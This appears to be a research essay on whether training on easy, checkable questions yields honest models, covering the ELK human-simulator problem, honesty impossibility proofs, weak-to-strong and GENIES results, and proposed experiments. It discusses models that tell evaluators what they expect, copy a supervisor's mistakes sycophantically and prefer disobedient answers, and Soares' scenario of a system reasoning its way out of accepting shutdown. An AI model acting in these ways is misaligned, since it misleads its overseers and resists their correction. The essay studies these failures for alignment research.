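| What happens | Training cases | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | 100 | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | 0 | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer all 1,000 training questions correctly. Another million cases of the same two kinds would not separate them. Bayes' rule expresses this as

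P(T | D) / P(S | D) = [P(D | T) / P(D | S)] × [P(T) / P(S)],

where T is the translator, S the simulator and D the training data. Both fit the data perfectly, so the fraction in the middle is 1, and the odds are the same after the data as before. Training a neural network is not literally an application of Bayes' rule, but the same point holds. Something other than the labels has to decide which reporter the owners get.

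If thieves used the photograph in 10 of the 1,000 cases and fooled the labellers each time, the simulator would still match all 1,000 labels but the translator would match only 990, so training would favour the simulator. Ten random labelling errors would not have this effect, because neither reporter could predict them.

The blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates the result with an invented conversation. A model that calculates what its questioner is likely to believe tells him it is completely honest. It answers "All problems are caused by your outgroup" when he asks for an important superintelligent insight.

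### How much the impossibility theorems rule out

Friedl and colleagues turn this story into mathematics. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. Formally, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ,

where Pr_A stands for the model's own probabilities. A model can therefore be honest and wrong.

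In one example of easy-to-hard generalization, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and all the labels are right. A model trained on these labels could learn to predict whether code is correct, or whether the engineer would think it is correct. These predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

One proof shows that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every robustly capable model will be dishonest and simulate the evaluator. A second shows that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, the training may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator, as long as the training does not favor one robustly capable model over another.

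The second impossibility result is the relevant one for easy labels. It rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not show that dishonesty is likely. It also assumes that training does not favour any model over others that perform equally well. Real training starts from a pre-trained model and may change it only slightly, which could make one kind of reporter more likely than the other.

Even the result about mistaken labels may not apply to short training runs. Burns and colleagues found that students often improved on their weak supervisor at first and began to copy its mistakes only later. Stopping early enough could avoid much of the copying, but without correct labels it is hard to know when to stop.

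Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected any strategy for which they found one plausible counterexample. They also discuss ways to make training prefer the translator. One idea, from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, most of which a human simulator ignores. But a simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities a person would consider, so its answers would depend on the state without revealing anything in it.

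A method for eliciting a model's knowledge could be valuable even if it worked only in easier cases, where there is little doubt about what the model knows. The abstract of a talk by Christiano, which Gerlach posted under the same title as the 2021 paper, argues that eliciting knowledge in these cases alone "would go much of the way towards safely deploying powerful AI".

### Which reporter pre-training favours

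Christiano and colleagues themselves find it "prima facie plausible" that a reporter trained on easy questions would generalize honestly. The predictor already understands the situation, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. A reporter that instead simulated human answers would also need a detailed model of how people form beliefs.

Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this. On a selection of their language benchmarks, a linear probe fitted to a model's activations with correct labels was 72% accurate, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. They then fine-tuned the model on a weak supervisor's labels before fitting the probe with correct ones. The probe's accuracy rose to 78%, which closes

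(78 − 72) / (82 − 72) = 60%

of the gap. So training on partly wrong labels made the right answers easier to read from the activations. The results for "quirky" models point the same way, since probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth even where the model's output did not.

But pre-training also teaches a language model what people believe, because it learns by predicting what people write. The students in these experiments had much less practice at predicting their supervisors, which were small language models, so copying the supervisors' mistakes was probably harder for them than copying human mistakes would be for a future model.

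To test what happens when copying is easy, Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's opinion to every prompt and asked for the student's. The share of the performance gap that students recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% on average. With the method that encourages students to favour their own answers, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%. The test is extreme because the student only had to repeat a word from the prompt. Copying also earned a better training score than answering correctly, as it did in the vault example when the photographs fooled the labellers.

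Another experiment varied the kind of mistakes the supervisor made while keeping their number the same. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce its mistakes and hardly improved on it. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random. Easy labels therefore have an advantage over weak ones, because people make fewer mistakes on easy questions and a model gains less by learning to predict them. But correct labels only remove the reward for copying mistakes, and the vault example shows that a simulator can still survive training.

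### Training on one kind of instruction and testing on another

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested which concept a model learns when its training data fits several. They assembled 69 pairs of training and test sets. They trained reward models to choose which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested the models on a different kind of instruction. Most of the results below come from LLaMA-30B, an open model from 2023.

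Their measure is called elicitation:

El = S / T,

where S is the model's accuracy on the test set after training on the other set, and T is the best accuracy the researchers could get by training on the test task itself. T is an estimate of what the model is capable of. For example, a model trained on Python programming instructions was right on 84% of questions about American history, which was 87% of the accuracy it was capable of.

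This ratio has no baseline, unlike the Supervision Gap Recovered. A coin toss would be right half the time, so an El of 50% can mean that the training brought out nothing. The model trained on easy versions of Raven's matrices, a test in which one completes a pattern of shapes, scored 75% on much harder ones. If it was capable of nearly 100%, then it recovered about half of the distance between chance and its capability:

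(75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 50%.

After training on ordinary programming instructions, the model reached an El of 96% on problems in an invented version of Python, one of the best results. Pre-training data presumably contains little text like this, so the result shows that training can carry over to an unusual format. It is weak evidence about tasks beyond the model's knowledge, because the invented version shares most of its rules with real Python and the model only had to choose between two answers.

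The researchers then designed test sets to find out what the models had learned. In a simplified example, the instruction asks for an animal that barks and tells the model not to answer in capitals, "even though if you did you would receive $100". Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient answer. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and imitated common human misconceptions. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to judge something that usually goes with following instructions, such as whether the response resembles what a helpful person on the internet would write, rather than whether it follows the instructions.

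The models often chose the response that was more likely under the original language model. LLaMA-30B did so on 70% of the test examples but chose the correct response on only 66%. Larger models did better on tests that were merely very different from the training data, but on average they did no better on tests designed to expose when a model had learned the wrong concept.

Truth probes and related methods helped only a little. The researchers selected 15 difficult pairs and measured how much each method gained over the rule about surprise, as a share of the model's capability. The highest possible score was about 48%. The best method, which uses the difference between average activations for good and bad responses, gained 12%, while ordinary fine-tuning gained 4%. Even the best method was near or below chance on six of the 15 pairs.

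These scores are low partly because the researchers chose the 15 pairs by looking for ones where ordinary fine-tuning did badly. The models are also old, and current ones might not choose the disobedient answer in the $100 test. But the ambiguity in the training data does not depend on the model. In ordinary instructions, the obedient response is usually also the helpful, accurate and unsurprising one, so even good labels don't distinguish between these qualities. More recent work has found similar weaknesses, including truth probes that failed on sycophantic lies and others that followed a professor's opinion. The main conclusion, that training on clear cases does not by default produce a general concept of truth or obedience, therefore still seems right.

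### When training on aligned behaviour fades

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) covers behaviour more broadly. It describes an experiment with a model about the size of the reasoning model o4-mini. After pre-training, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well and a second copy on the same number about AI systems that choose to behave badly. A third copy received neither set. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and related questions, with no safety training.

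On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents behaved similarly in all but two tests, and in one of those two, the copy trained on stories of bad behaviour did better. On tasks that involved using tools, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

The effect therefore weakened as the tests became less like the training documents. The researchers suggest that both kinds of document may have helped in conversations by making alignment more salient. They describe the results as early, and the training documents were stories about other AI systems, so the results are only indirect evidence about training on labelled easy questions. They do show that a model can give better answers about how an AI should behave without behaving better when it carries out tasks.

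### Whether capabilities generalize further than alignment

Nate Soares, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI risk, expects this problem to get much worse. He predicts that at some point an AI system will become good enough at reasoning to master fields far from its training, such as physics and biotechnology. He thinks its abilities will carry over to these fields but its alignment will not, which he calls the "sharp left turn".

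His main argument is that good reasoning has a simple underlying structure, as arithmetic does, and that many different tasks teach that same structure. A system that is slightly wrong about the world will tend to become more accurate. No similar process moves its goals towards what its developers intended, because a system can reason equally well in pursuit of almost any goal. For example, if developers have trained a system to accept being shut down, better reasoning may lead it to realize that being shut down would prevent it from achieving its goals.

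He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented contraception rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes.

Human evolution is an imperfect comparison for language model training. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness while natural selection was shaping their desires, so they could not have pursued it deliberately. A language model has already read a great deal about honesty when its developers train it to be honest. On the elicitation view, the training only has to connect the model's behaviour to a concept it already has. Soares accepts that models may understand human morality, but he doesn't find this very reassuring, because a mind can understand a value without being motivated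 by it. He also accepts that developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee problems and adjust their methods.

Honesty may also be a special case. A direct translator reports what the model knows, so its answers improve as the model learns more. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable model with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Growing ability could help alignment in this way. But a human simulator would also get better at giving people the answers they expect.

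The experimental results are mixed. In the GENIES tests, larger models generalized better to very different tasks but no better when the intended concept conflicted with another one, which is roughly what Soares would predict. In OpenAI's experiment, alignment scores rose in every conversation test except blackmail during reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. That is evidence against a simple version of his claim, in which any gain in ability erodes good behaviour.

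Neither experiment involved a leap in ability of the kind he describes. Soares acknowledges that people who doubt his view now may go on doubting it until it is too late, because he expects little further warning. He says that he might change his mind if there were a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if systems reached certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. A more modest claim, that abilities carry over to unfamiliar tasks more readily than intended behaviour does, is easier to test and has better support.

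### What easy data would have to achieve

Alignment might require several things of a model, some much more demanding than others. This section covers them in rough order of difficulty, using the linguist's unwritten language as an example.

1. Truthful reports of existing knowledge. The model has read a grammar of a neighbouring language, and reports what it contains when the linguist asks. Easy examples often seem to be enough for this on familiar kinds of question, though a user's mistaken opinion can still lead the model astray.

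2. Truthful reports of new findings. While working through the linguist's recordings, the model discovers a rule of word order that nobody has described. It reports the rule and also the sentences that don't fit. The linguist can't have labelled this answer in advance, and she may not be able to check it quickly.

3. Admission of ignorance. The model replies that it doesn't know the word for "salt". This goes beyond honesty as Friedl and colleagues define it. If the model considered 50,000 words equally likely, naming any one of them would count as honest. Supervisors can train a model to abstain with questions that they can check and it can't answer, but it is uncertain how well this carries over to harder subjects.

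4. Intended conduct in new situations. The linguist gives the model access to her archive and asks it to finish the dictionary by Friday. It leaves gaps where it has no evidence, and doesn't invent entries or alter the recordings. Truthful answers to her questions would help her notice if it had done either, but only if she thought to ask. Current evidence is least encouraging here, because training that changes what a model says about good behaviour may not change what it does.

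None of this requires easy data to teach the model the word for "salt". The linguist can supply the word later, or the model can leave the entry blank.

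## Experiments that could test generalization beyond the model's knowledge

A researcher could test the linguist's case by training a model on easy vocabulary questions and then asking it for the word for "salt". The result would do little to settle the dispute, because all sides predict that the model will fail. If it succeeded, the most likely explanation would be that its training data contained the word.

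Testing models near the limits of their knowledge would be more useful. Experiments could test whether a model can find a method it was never shown, whether easy examples still help when it has the facts but has never seen them used to answer questions, and whether its answers indicate what it doesn't know.

### What a valid test requires

To test generalization beyond a model's knowledge, researchers have to show that the model lacks the knowledge. A good score on new questions about old chemistry doesn't test this, because the model may already know the chemistry. Wrong answers aren't enough to show that knowledge is missing, because models often fail to recall facts they have encoded. Stronger evidence would combine a search of the training data, many attempts at differently worded questions, and a probe of the model's activations. Most leading developers keep their training data secret,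 so outsiders can't search it.

Experiments also have to vary difficulty separately from familiarity, because harder material can also be less familiar. College chemistry, for example, is harder than third-grade science and less common on the web. An experimenter could give a model short and long calculations in ordinary notation, then the same calculations in an invented notation. If accuracy falls with length in both notations, length itself causes errors. Unfamiliarity also causes errors if the model gets even the short calculations wrong in the invented notation.

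The experimenter needs reliable answers to the hard questions, even though the supervisor she is imitating would not have them. She also has to make sure that neither the training examples nor the prompt supplies the missing information, which can happen by accident. For example, if a question about the unwritten language has four options and three are French words, a model can pick the fourth without knowing the language.

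A useful control is to ask the same questions again with the missing material in the prompt. If the model still fails, the questions are hard for some other reason, and its failure without the material is poor evidence of missing knowledge.

### Why SGR misleads when knowledge is missing

The Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) can be fairly high even when training on easy data has barely helped. The scores below are invented examples for hard questions with four options each.

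| Model | Untrained | After easy data | After hard data | Gain from easy data | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | 40% | 60% | 62% | 20 points | 20/22 = 91% |
| Lacks the knowledge | 25% | 27% | 28% | 2 points | 2/3 = 67% |

The second model gained two points and may still be guessing, although an SGR of 67% sounds like a moderate success. The ratio is also very unstable. SGR would be 200% if hard data had given 26%, and −200% if it had given 24%.

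Comparing the gains directly, 20 points against 2, avoids this problem. Each gain needs an error bar. With 1,000 questions in each of two independent tests, the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain is

2 ± 196 · √(0.25 · 0.75/1,000 + 0.27 · 0.73/1,000) ≈ 2 ± 3.8 points,

which includes zero. The larger gain is 20 ± 4.3 points. To reduce the margin on the smaller gain to one point, the researchers would need nearly 15,000 questions, or somewhat fewer if they gave both versions of the model the same questions and compared them one by one. Hase and colleagues did calculate intervals for SGR by repeatedly resampling their results. Such an interval would reveal that the 67% is uncertain, but not that the gain behind it is tiny.

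The gain from training on hard data is also worth reporting. If hard data helps a lot and easy data doesn't, the hard questions share something learnable that the easy ones lack. If neither helps, the questions may have nothing in common, as with questions about the locations of small towns.

### Questions whose answers nobody has published

The simplest precaution is to use private questions, or questions written after the model's training data was collected. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes an example called First Proof. Its organisers collected problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research, with short, unpublished proofs. In the second round, they ran four AI systems on ten problems, seven of which received at least one passing grade. Grading the 39 proofs by hand took 30 expert referees.

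Unpublished problems rule out seen answers, but not leakage.

Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark, also called FrontierMath Erdős, uses problems that nobody had solved when they chose them. The problems come from the many hundreds posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom catalogues on a website. In August 2026, Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open, looking for the most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so a computer can check the proof. A separate program confirms that the model has proved the exact statement and has not assumed anything extra.

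Lean's check is much more dependable than some alternatives. Another set of open problems uses a custom program to check each answer, and in July 2026 its organisers removed two problems because the programs could not reliably recognize correct solutions. With Lean, a model can also succeed on a false conjecture by proving the opposite.

Five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two, and the other four models solved none. That difference alone could easily be due to chance, but Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra repeatedly, sometimes with larger budgets. Over all runs, it solved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, and it solved three more conjectures at least once.

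According to Epoch AI's web page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 originally unsolved problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of mathematical results. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, can exclude solved problems when it compares models whose training data is recent enough to include the solutions. None of the models it had tested by 29 October had a published training cut-off later than June 2026.

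One of the conjectures Astra disproved concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property because its 16 possible selections (counting the empty one) give the 16 totals from 0 to 15. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra used linear algebra to construct counterexamples.

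Mathematicians knew linear algebra long before 1931, so the disproof looks more like a new combination of known ideas than a case of missing knowledge. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that an open problem may need only a small change to existing methods, and that experts can take a long time to judge how new an idea is. They also gave the models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, which could have contained a method that a model lacked.

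Failures are hard to interpret as well, because a model may find an argument but be unable to write it in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes an earlier success in which an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about distances between points. The proof was 18 pages long, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean.

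FrontierMath Erdős does not test easy-to-hard generalization as it stands. To test it, researchers would have to fine-tune one copy of a model on easy, solved problems and compare it with a copy that has not been fine-tuned. They could not calculate SGR for unsolved problems, because that requires hard training data with solutions. With success rates near 3%, they would also struggle to detect any gain.

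### Models that never read about the subject

Another approach is to control the model's pre-training data. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reports that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, using only English text from before 1931. The model should therefore know nothing about digital computers.

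*Introducing talkie* describes a test of whether talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, could learn to program in Python from examples in its prompt. The developers counted the problems that each model solved at least once in 100 attempts. One task was to write a function that decodes a rotation cipher, after seeing the function that encodes it. A rotation cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding means moving the letters back. People used such ciphers long before 1931, and the examples in the prompt showed what Python looks like. A correct answer would therefore show that the model can combine old knowledge with new rules, but not that it can solve the task without being given those rules.

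talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers' model page, also lists a twin with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation, for comparing vintage models with modern ones. The twin shows how well a model of this size does when it has the modern knowledge. Without it, nobody could tell ignorance from a general lack of ability. The page also mentions a version of talkie that learned to follow instructions partly from another language model's judgements. If that judge was a modern model, some modern knowledge could have come in through its preferences, so the original version is safer for experiments.

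Old collections can contain later text by mistake, such as a modern preface in a scanned book. To look for this, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares models' prediction error on text from before and after their cut-off dates. Its main model's error was 30% higher on the later text, at 1.604 bits per byte compared with 1.235. A model that had not seen later text should show such a rise. But writing styles also changed after 1913, and an average over a lot of text cannot show that a particular fact is absent.

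Developers can also remove a single topic from the pre-training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) pre-trained models on data filtered to remove material related to dangerous biology. The aim was safety, but the same method would work with a harmless topic, such as sailing. Even after filtering, a model might work out a good deal about sailing from texts on wind and tides.

It is important to compare a model that lacks some knowledge with a twin that has it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) discusses Evo 2, a model of genomes whose developers left certain viruses out of its training data. Other researchers later improved some of its abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes. Nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so it is hard to say how much ability the filter removed. The paper also describes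 a technique that confines knowledge of a topic to a small part of the network during training. Deleting that part from a copy of the model would give a well-matched pair for testing generalization.

The cost of pre-training is a serious obstacle to these experiments. A small model trained on a controlled corpus may be too weak to show anything, and a large public model has already read about almost everything. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) ran into both problems. The researchers first fine-tuned a 110-million-parameter model on astronomy texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Geocentric statements fell from 3.3% of its outputs to 1.9%, and the researchers could not conclude whether a model might reason its way to a sun-centred system. They then tried a pre-trained Qwen model, which could already write like a premodern astronomer before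 they had trained it.

Filtering could also separate the elicitation view from the leakage objection, which ordinary benchmarks can't do. A developer could train one model on pre-training data that keeps the chemistry textbooks but leaves out every exam question with a worked answer, and train an otherwise identical model on both. If easy examples brought out chemistry knowledge equally well in the two models, leaked human performance could not explain it. If they helped only the model that had seen the worked answers, the leakage objection would be right, at least for chemistry. Nobody appears to have tried this with language models.

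### Invented languages and worlds

Testing a model on an invented language takes far fewer resources. The experimenter knows every correct answer, and no text in the language existed when the developer collected the training data. In one task from *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), for example, a model has to translate text using strict rules. Language A has no pronouns, while language B uses "vf" for "he", "px" for "she" and "zd" for "they".

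Some constructed languages aren't new to models. Klingon and Lojban, for example, have published manuals that may well be in a model's training data. *ConlangBench* (2026) explores both models' existing knowledge of constructed languages and how models learn them, but only the learning is relevant here.

In this design, the model can only guess if it has no way to learn the rules, but stating them in the prompt would supply the knowledge that is supposed to be missing. A useful compromise is to let easy examples imply the rules. The experimenter could train a model on three-word sentences, then test it on sentences with clauses inside other clauses. Testing the same sentences in English would show how much of the difficulty comes from the structure alone. The experimenter could also withhold some of the vocabulary, so that the only good response to those words is "I don't know".

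An invented language may still share many features with real ones, like the invented Python in the GENIES tests, so a model that does well may be relying on general knowledge of grammar.

Researchers who use invented worlds must also decide how to mark open-ended answers. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) registers its plans in advance, uses two judges and has people audit the verdicts. This makes it harder for researchers to look at the answers and then choose a standard that favours the result they expected.

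### Corpora of invented facts

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) already used a controlled corpus to test whether a model that learns a new fact also changes its answers about related facts. They created a corpus of 204 million tokens about a partly invented world and trained an 83-million-parameter model on it from scratch. The model memorized more than 90% of the corpus's 100,000 true facts.

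Some facts in this world make others more likely. A person who attended a school of architecture, for instance, is probably an architect. The researchers could therefore calculate what an ideal reasoner would believe. If n_u sentences say that a person attended school u, the reasoner's probability for that school is

p(u) = (1 + n_u) / Σᵥ (1 + n_v),

where the sum runs over all the schools. The probability of an occupation d is then

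p(d) = Σᵤ p(d | u) · p(u).

Suppose there are only two schools, and that 80% of people from the architecture school and 5% from the law school become architects. Nine sentences say that Ann attended the architecture school and one says she attended the law school. The reasoner gives the architecture school a probability of 10/12, so the probability that Ann is an architect is 0.8 · 10/12 + 0.05 · 2/12 ≈ 68%. New evidence for the law school with the weight of 1,000 sentences lowers this to about 6%.

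The researchers looked at cases where a new fact should have changed the most likely answer about a related one. After they edited the new fact into the language model, it always gave that fact correctly, but it agreed with the ideal reasoner on only 1% of the related facts, down from 97% before the edit.

The main advantage of this design is that researchers know exactly how confident the model should be, even about facts the corpus leaves uncertain. Its weakness is the model itself, which Hase says in his slides fits the data but is "not a very interesting model".

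Researchers can avoid this weakness by adding invented facts to an existing large model. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They fine-tuned the model on documents about two separate sets of categories. The documents stated facts like "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", but with made-up names. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in writing about the first set, rewarding correct answers.

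The model became better at drawing conclusions about both sets of facts, although the reinforcement learning had included no questions about the second. Adding conclusions about the first set to the training documents did not help the model with the second. Reinforcement learning had taught the model a way of using facts that carried over to facts of a similar form.

The model still had trouble with reversals. In a separate test with invented celebrities, it learned descriptions of named people, then had to supply the name for a description. It often reasoned by recalling one name after another and checking whether each fitted the description. This sometimes worked, but the model did much better with the documents in its prompt, which shows that the questions were answerable and that the difficulty was in retrieving the facts from its weights.

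### How reasoning can leak held-out facts

Written reasoning creates a problem for experiments like this one. Suppose the first set includes the fact that glons are wems, and the second includes the facts that taps are dorfs and dorfs have tails. The researchers will later test whether the model can work out that taps have tails.

During reinforcement learning, the experimenters ask the model what kind of thing a glon is. The model writes that taps are dorfs, that dorfs have tails, that taps must therefore have tails, and that a glon is a wem. The final answer is correct, so the reward makes the whole passage more likely, including the conclusion about taps. The model has now practised the answer to a test question, even though no training question mentioned taps.

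Chaudhry and colleagues prevented this leakage by beginning the prompts for each set with a different phrase, so the model considered only that set's categories. They did not do this for the invented celebrities. They argue that leakage made no difference there, because the score was very close to that on similar reversals in the protected set. This argument is reasonable, but searching the written reasoning for names from the held-out set would be a more direct check.

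### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes using them to test whether a model can make discoveries. Researchers would make a model unlearn a known result and everything that leads to it, then give it basic axioms and tools and ask it to derive the result again. For example, they would remove the quadratic formula and its usual derivations but leave ordinary algebra. Lean or a hidden set of software tests would check the answer, and a success would count only if an audit found no sign that the removed knowledge was still in the model.

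Making a model unlearn a known result and then asking it to derive that result would let researchers choose a problem of any difficulty and check the answer. But this depends on unlearning that works, and current methods often hide knowledge without removing it. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) found that a model trained to answer "I don't know" about a topic refused most questions but still retained a lot of the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* likewise suggests that training after the fact typically fails to remove knowledge deeply. If such a model derived the quadratic formula, it might be remembering it. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because the unlearning might have damaged the model's algebra.

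The table separates what researchers have run from the easy-to-hard versions that seem to exist only as ideas.

| Design | Already run | Still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Private or later questions | First Proof | Train copies on easy or hard problems and compare them on the private set |
| Open problems | FrontierMath Erdős | Compare an untrained copy with one trained on easy, solved problems |
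| Text from before a certain date | Talkie's Python test | Show only short programs and test on long ones |
| Corpus with a topic removed | *Deep Ignorance* | Remove worked answers but keep the facts |
| Invented languages | Translation with the rules in the prompt | Train on short sentences and test on long ones, with some words withheld |
| Invented facts | Belief-revision and reasoning experiments | Train honesty first and add the facts afterwards |
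| Unlearning | Methods for removing knowledge, and tests of their success | Have the model derive the unlearned result again |

### Adding knowledge after the honesty training

The experiment most relevant to alignment would train a model to be honest before it has the knowledge. It could use an invented language of 600 words.

1. The researchers start with a base model, because a developer's earlier honesty training would blur the comparison. They train one copy on easy questions that people can check. The labels are correct answers where the model knows them and "I don't know" where it does not. A second copy gets no honesty training.
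2. They fine-tune both copies on documents about the language, written as ordinary prose without questions and answers. The documents teach 200 words plainly. They teach another 200 along with the story of a trader who misheard them and published a faulty glossary. The last 200 words appear nowhere.
3. They check which words each copy has learned by having it complete sentences in several wordings. They leave out any word it failed to learn.
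4. They ask each copy for all the remaining words. For the words the trader got wrong, half the prompts say that the questioner trusts his glossary and quote its entry. The other half don't mention it.
5. They give a third copy its honesty training after the documents, using other words from the same language. Its score is an estimate of the best result that honesty training could achieve.

The researchers include the trader's words to distinguish an honest model from one that says what people expect. Suppose the documents show that the word for "salt" is "tavi", but the trader wrote "oru". An honest model answers "tavi" whether the prompt says that the questioner trusts the trader's glossary or doesn't mention the glossary. A model that simulates its questioner answers "oru" to the first prompt and "tavi" to the second. Without the second prompt, the researchers could not tell whether a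 model that answers "oru" is simulating the questioner or doesn't know that the trader was wrong.

For the other words, a simple score is

H = T − F,

where T is the share of taught words that the model reports correctly and F is the share of withheld words for which it invents an answer. A model that always says "I don't know" scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that knows every taught word but never admits ignorance scores 1 − 1 = 0. Only a model that does both things well gets close to 1. If the copy with honesty training reported 80% of the taught words and invented 30% of the others, it would score 0.5. A copy without it might report 85% and invent 90%, for a score of −0.05. It would have shown slightly more knowledge and been much less honest.

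The researchers should also rotate the words among further copies, so that each word is plainly taught in one, misheard in another and withheld in a third. This controls for the possibility that the withheld words might be harder to guess. If the honesty training uses reinforcement learning with written reasoning, the order of the steps prevents one kind of leak, because the model can't practise facts it hasn't seen yet.

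The main complication is that adding knowledge can make a model less honest. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) comes closest to testing this. After fine-tuning on trivia questions, models became more likely to invent answers to questions beyond their knowledge. But linear probes could still separate the questions a model could answer from those it couldn't, so the models had kept an internal signal of their limits but no longer expressed it.

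The researchers could give another copy of the model the same honesty training and then fine-tune it on equally long documents about something unrelated. If this copy also became less honest about its old knowledge, the damage would come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the new facts. They could then use a probe to check whether the model still represented that knowledge internally but had stopped reporting it, or no longer represented it.

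Researchers could reasonably add questions that require combining facts, such as how to say "salt water" when the language has a rule for compounds. Given the 1% result of Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, they should not treat a wrong answer as dishonest, because the model may never have worked out what the facts imply. They should let the model reason in writing before it answers.

Nobody appears to have run the whole design. Chaudhry and colleagues tested a model on facts that were absent from its reinforcement learning, but the model had learned those facts beforehand, and they aimed to improve its reasoning rather than its honesty.

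### What each view predicts

Every view implies that generalization will fail on isolated missing facts, so the table covers three cases where the views differ. Few researchers have predicted the results of these experiments, so the entries are inferences from their arguments.

| View | Easy examples, for a model with the facts but no worked answers | Larger problems that follow an invented rule | Honesty about facts added later |
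|---|---|---|---|
| Easy examples bring out existing knowledge | About the usual gain | A gain if the model can already carry out the steps | Honest, if the training connected its answers to a general sense of what it knows |
| Pre-training had shown the model human performance | Little or no gain | A smaller gain than in familiar notation | Less honest than on familiar subjects |
| Generalization weakens as the difficulty gap grows | A gain on slightly harder questions and perhaps a loss on much harder ones | A gain that shrinks as the problems grow | Honest about simple facts, less so about those that take many steps |
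| Training can build abilities | Little from ten examples, possibly more from thousands | A large gain after enough small problems | No clear prediction |
| Easy labels can't rule out a human simulator | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | May answer "oru" when the questioner trusts the glossary |

Real results would probably be mixed. A model might gain half as much without worked answers as with them, which would mean that leakage explains part of the effect. Every comparison also has to use the same amount of training, because two claims that seem to conflict can both be right if one is about ten examples in a prompt and the other is about 10,000 labelled mazes.

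The honesty experiment is probably the best one to run first because it needs only fine-tuning, whereas removing worked answers means pre-training two large models. A good result would be limited evidence, since a model that is honest about vocabulary might still hide a flaw in its own code. A bad result would be more informative. If a model repeated the trader's mistakes to please a questioner when nothing was at stake, developers would have little reason to trust the same training with discoveries they cannot check.
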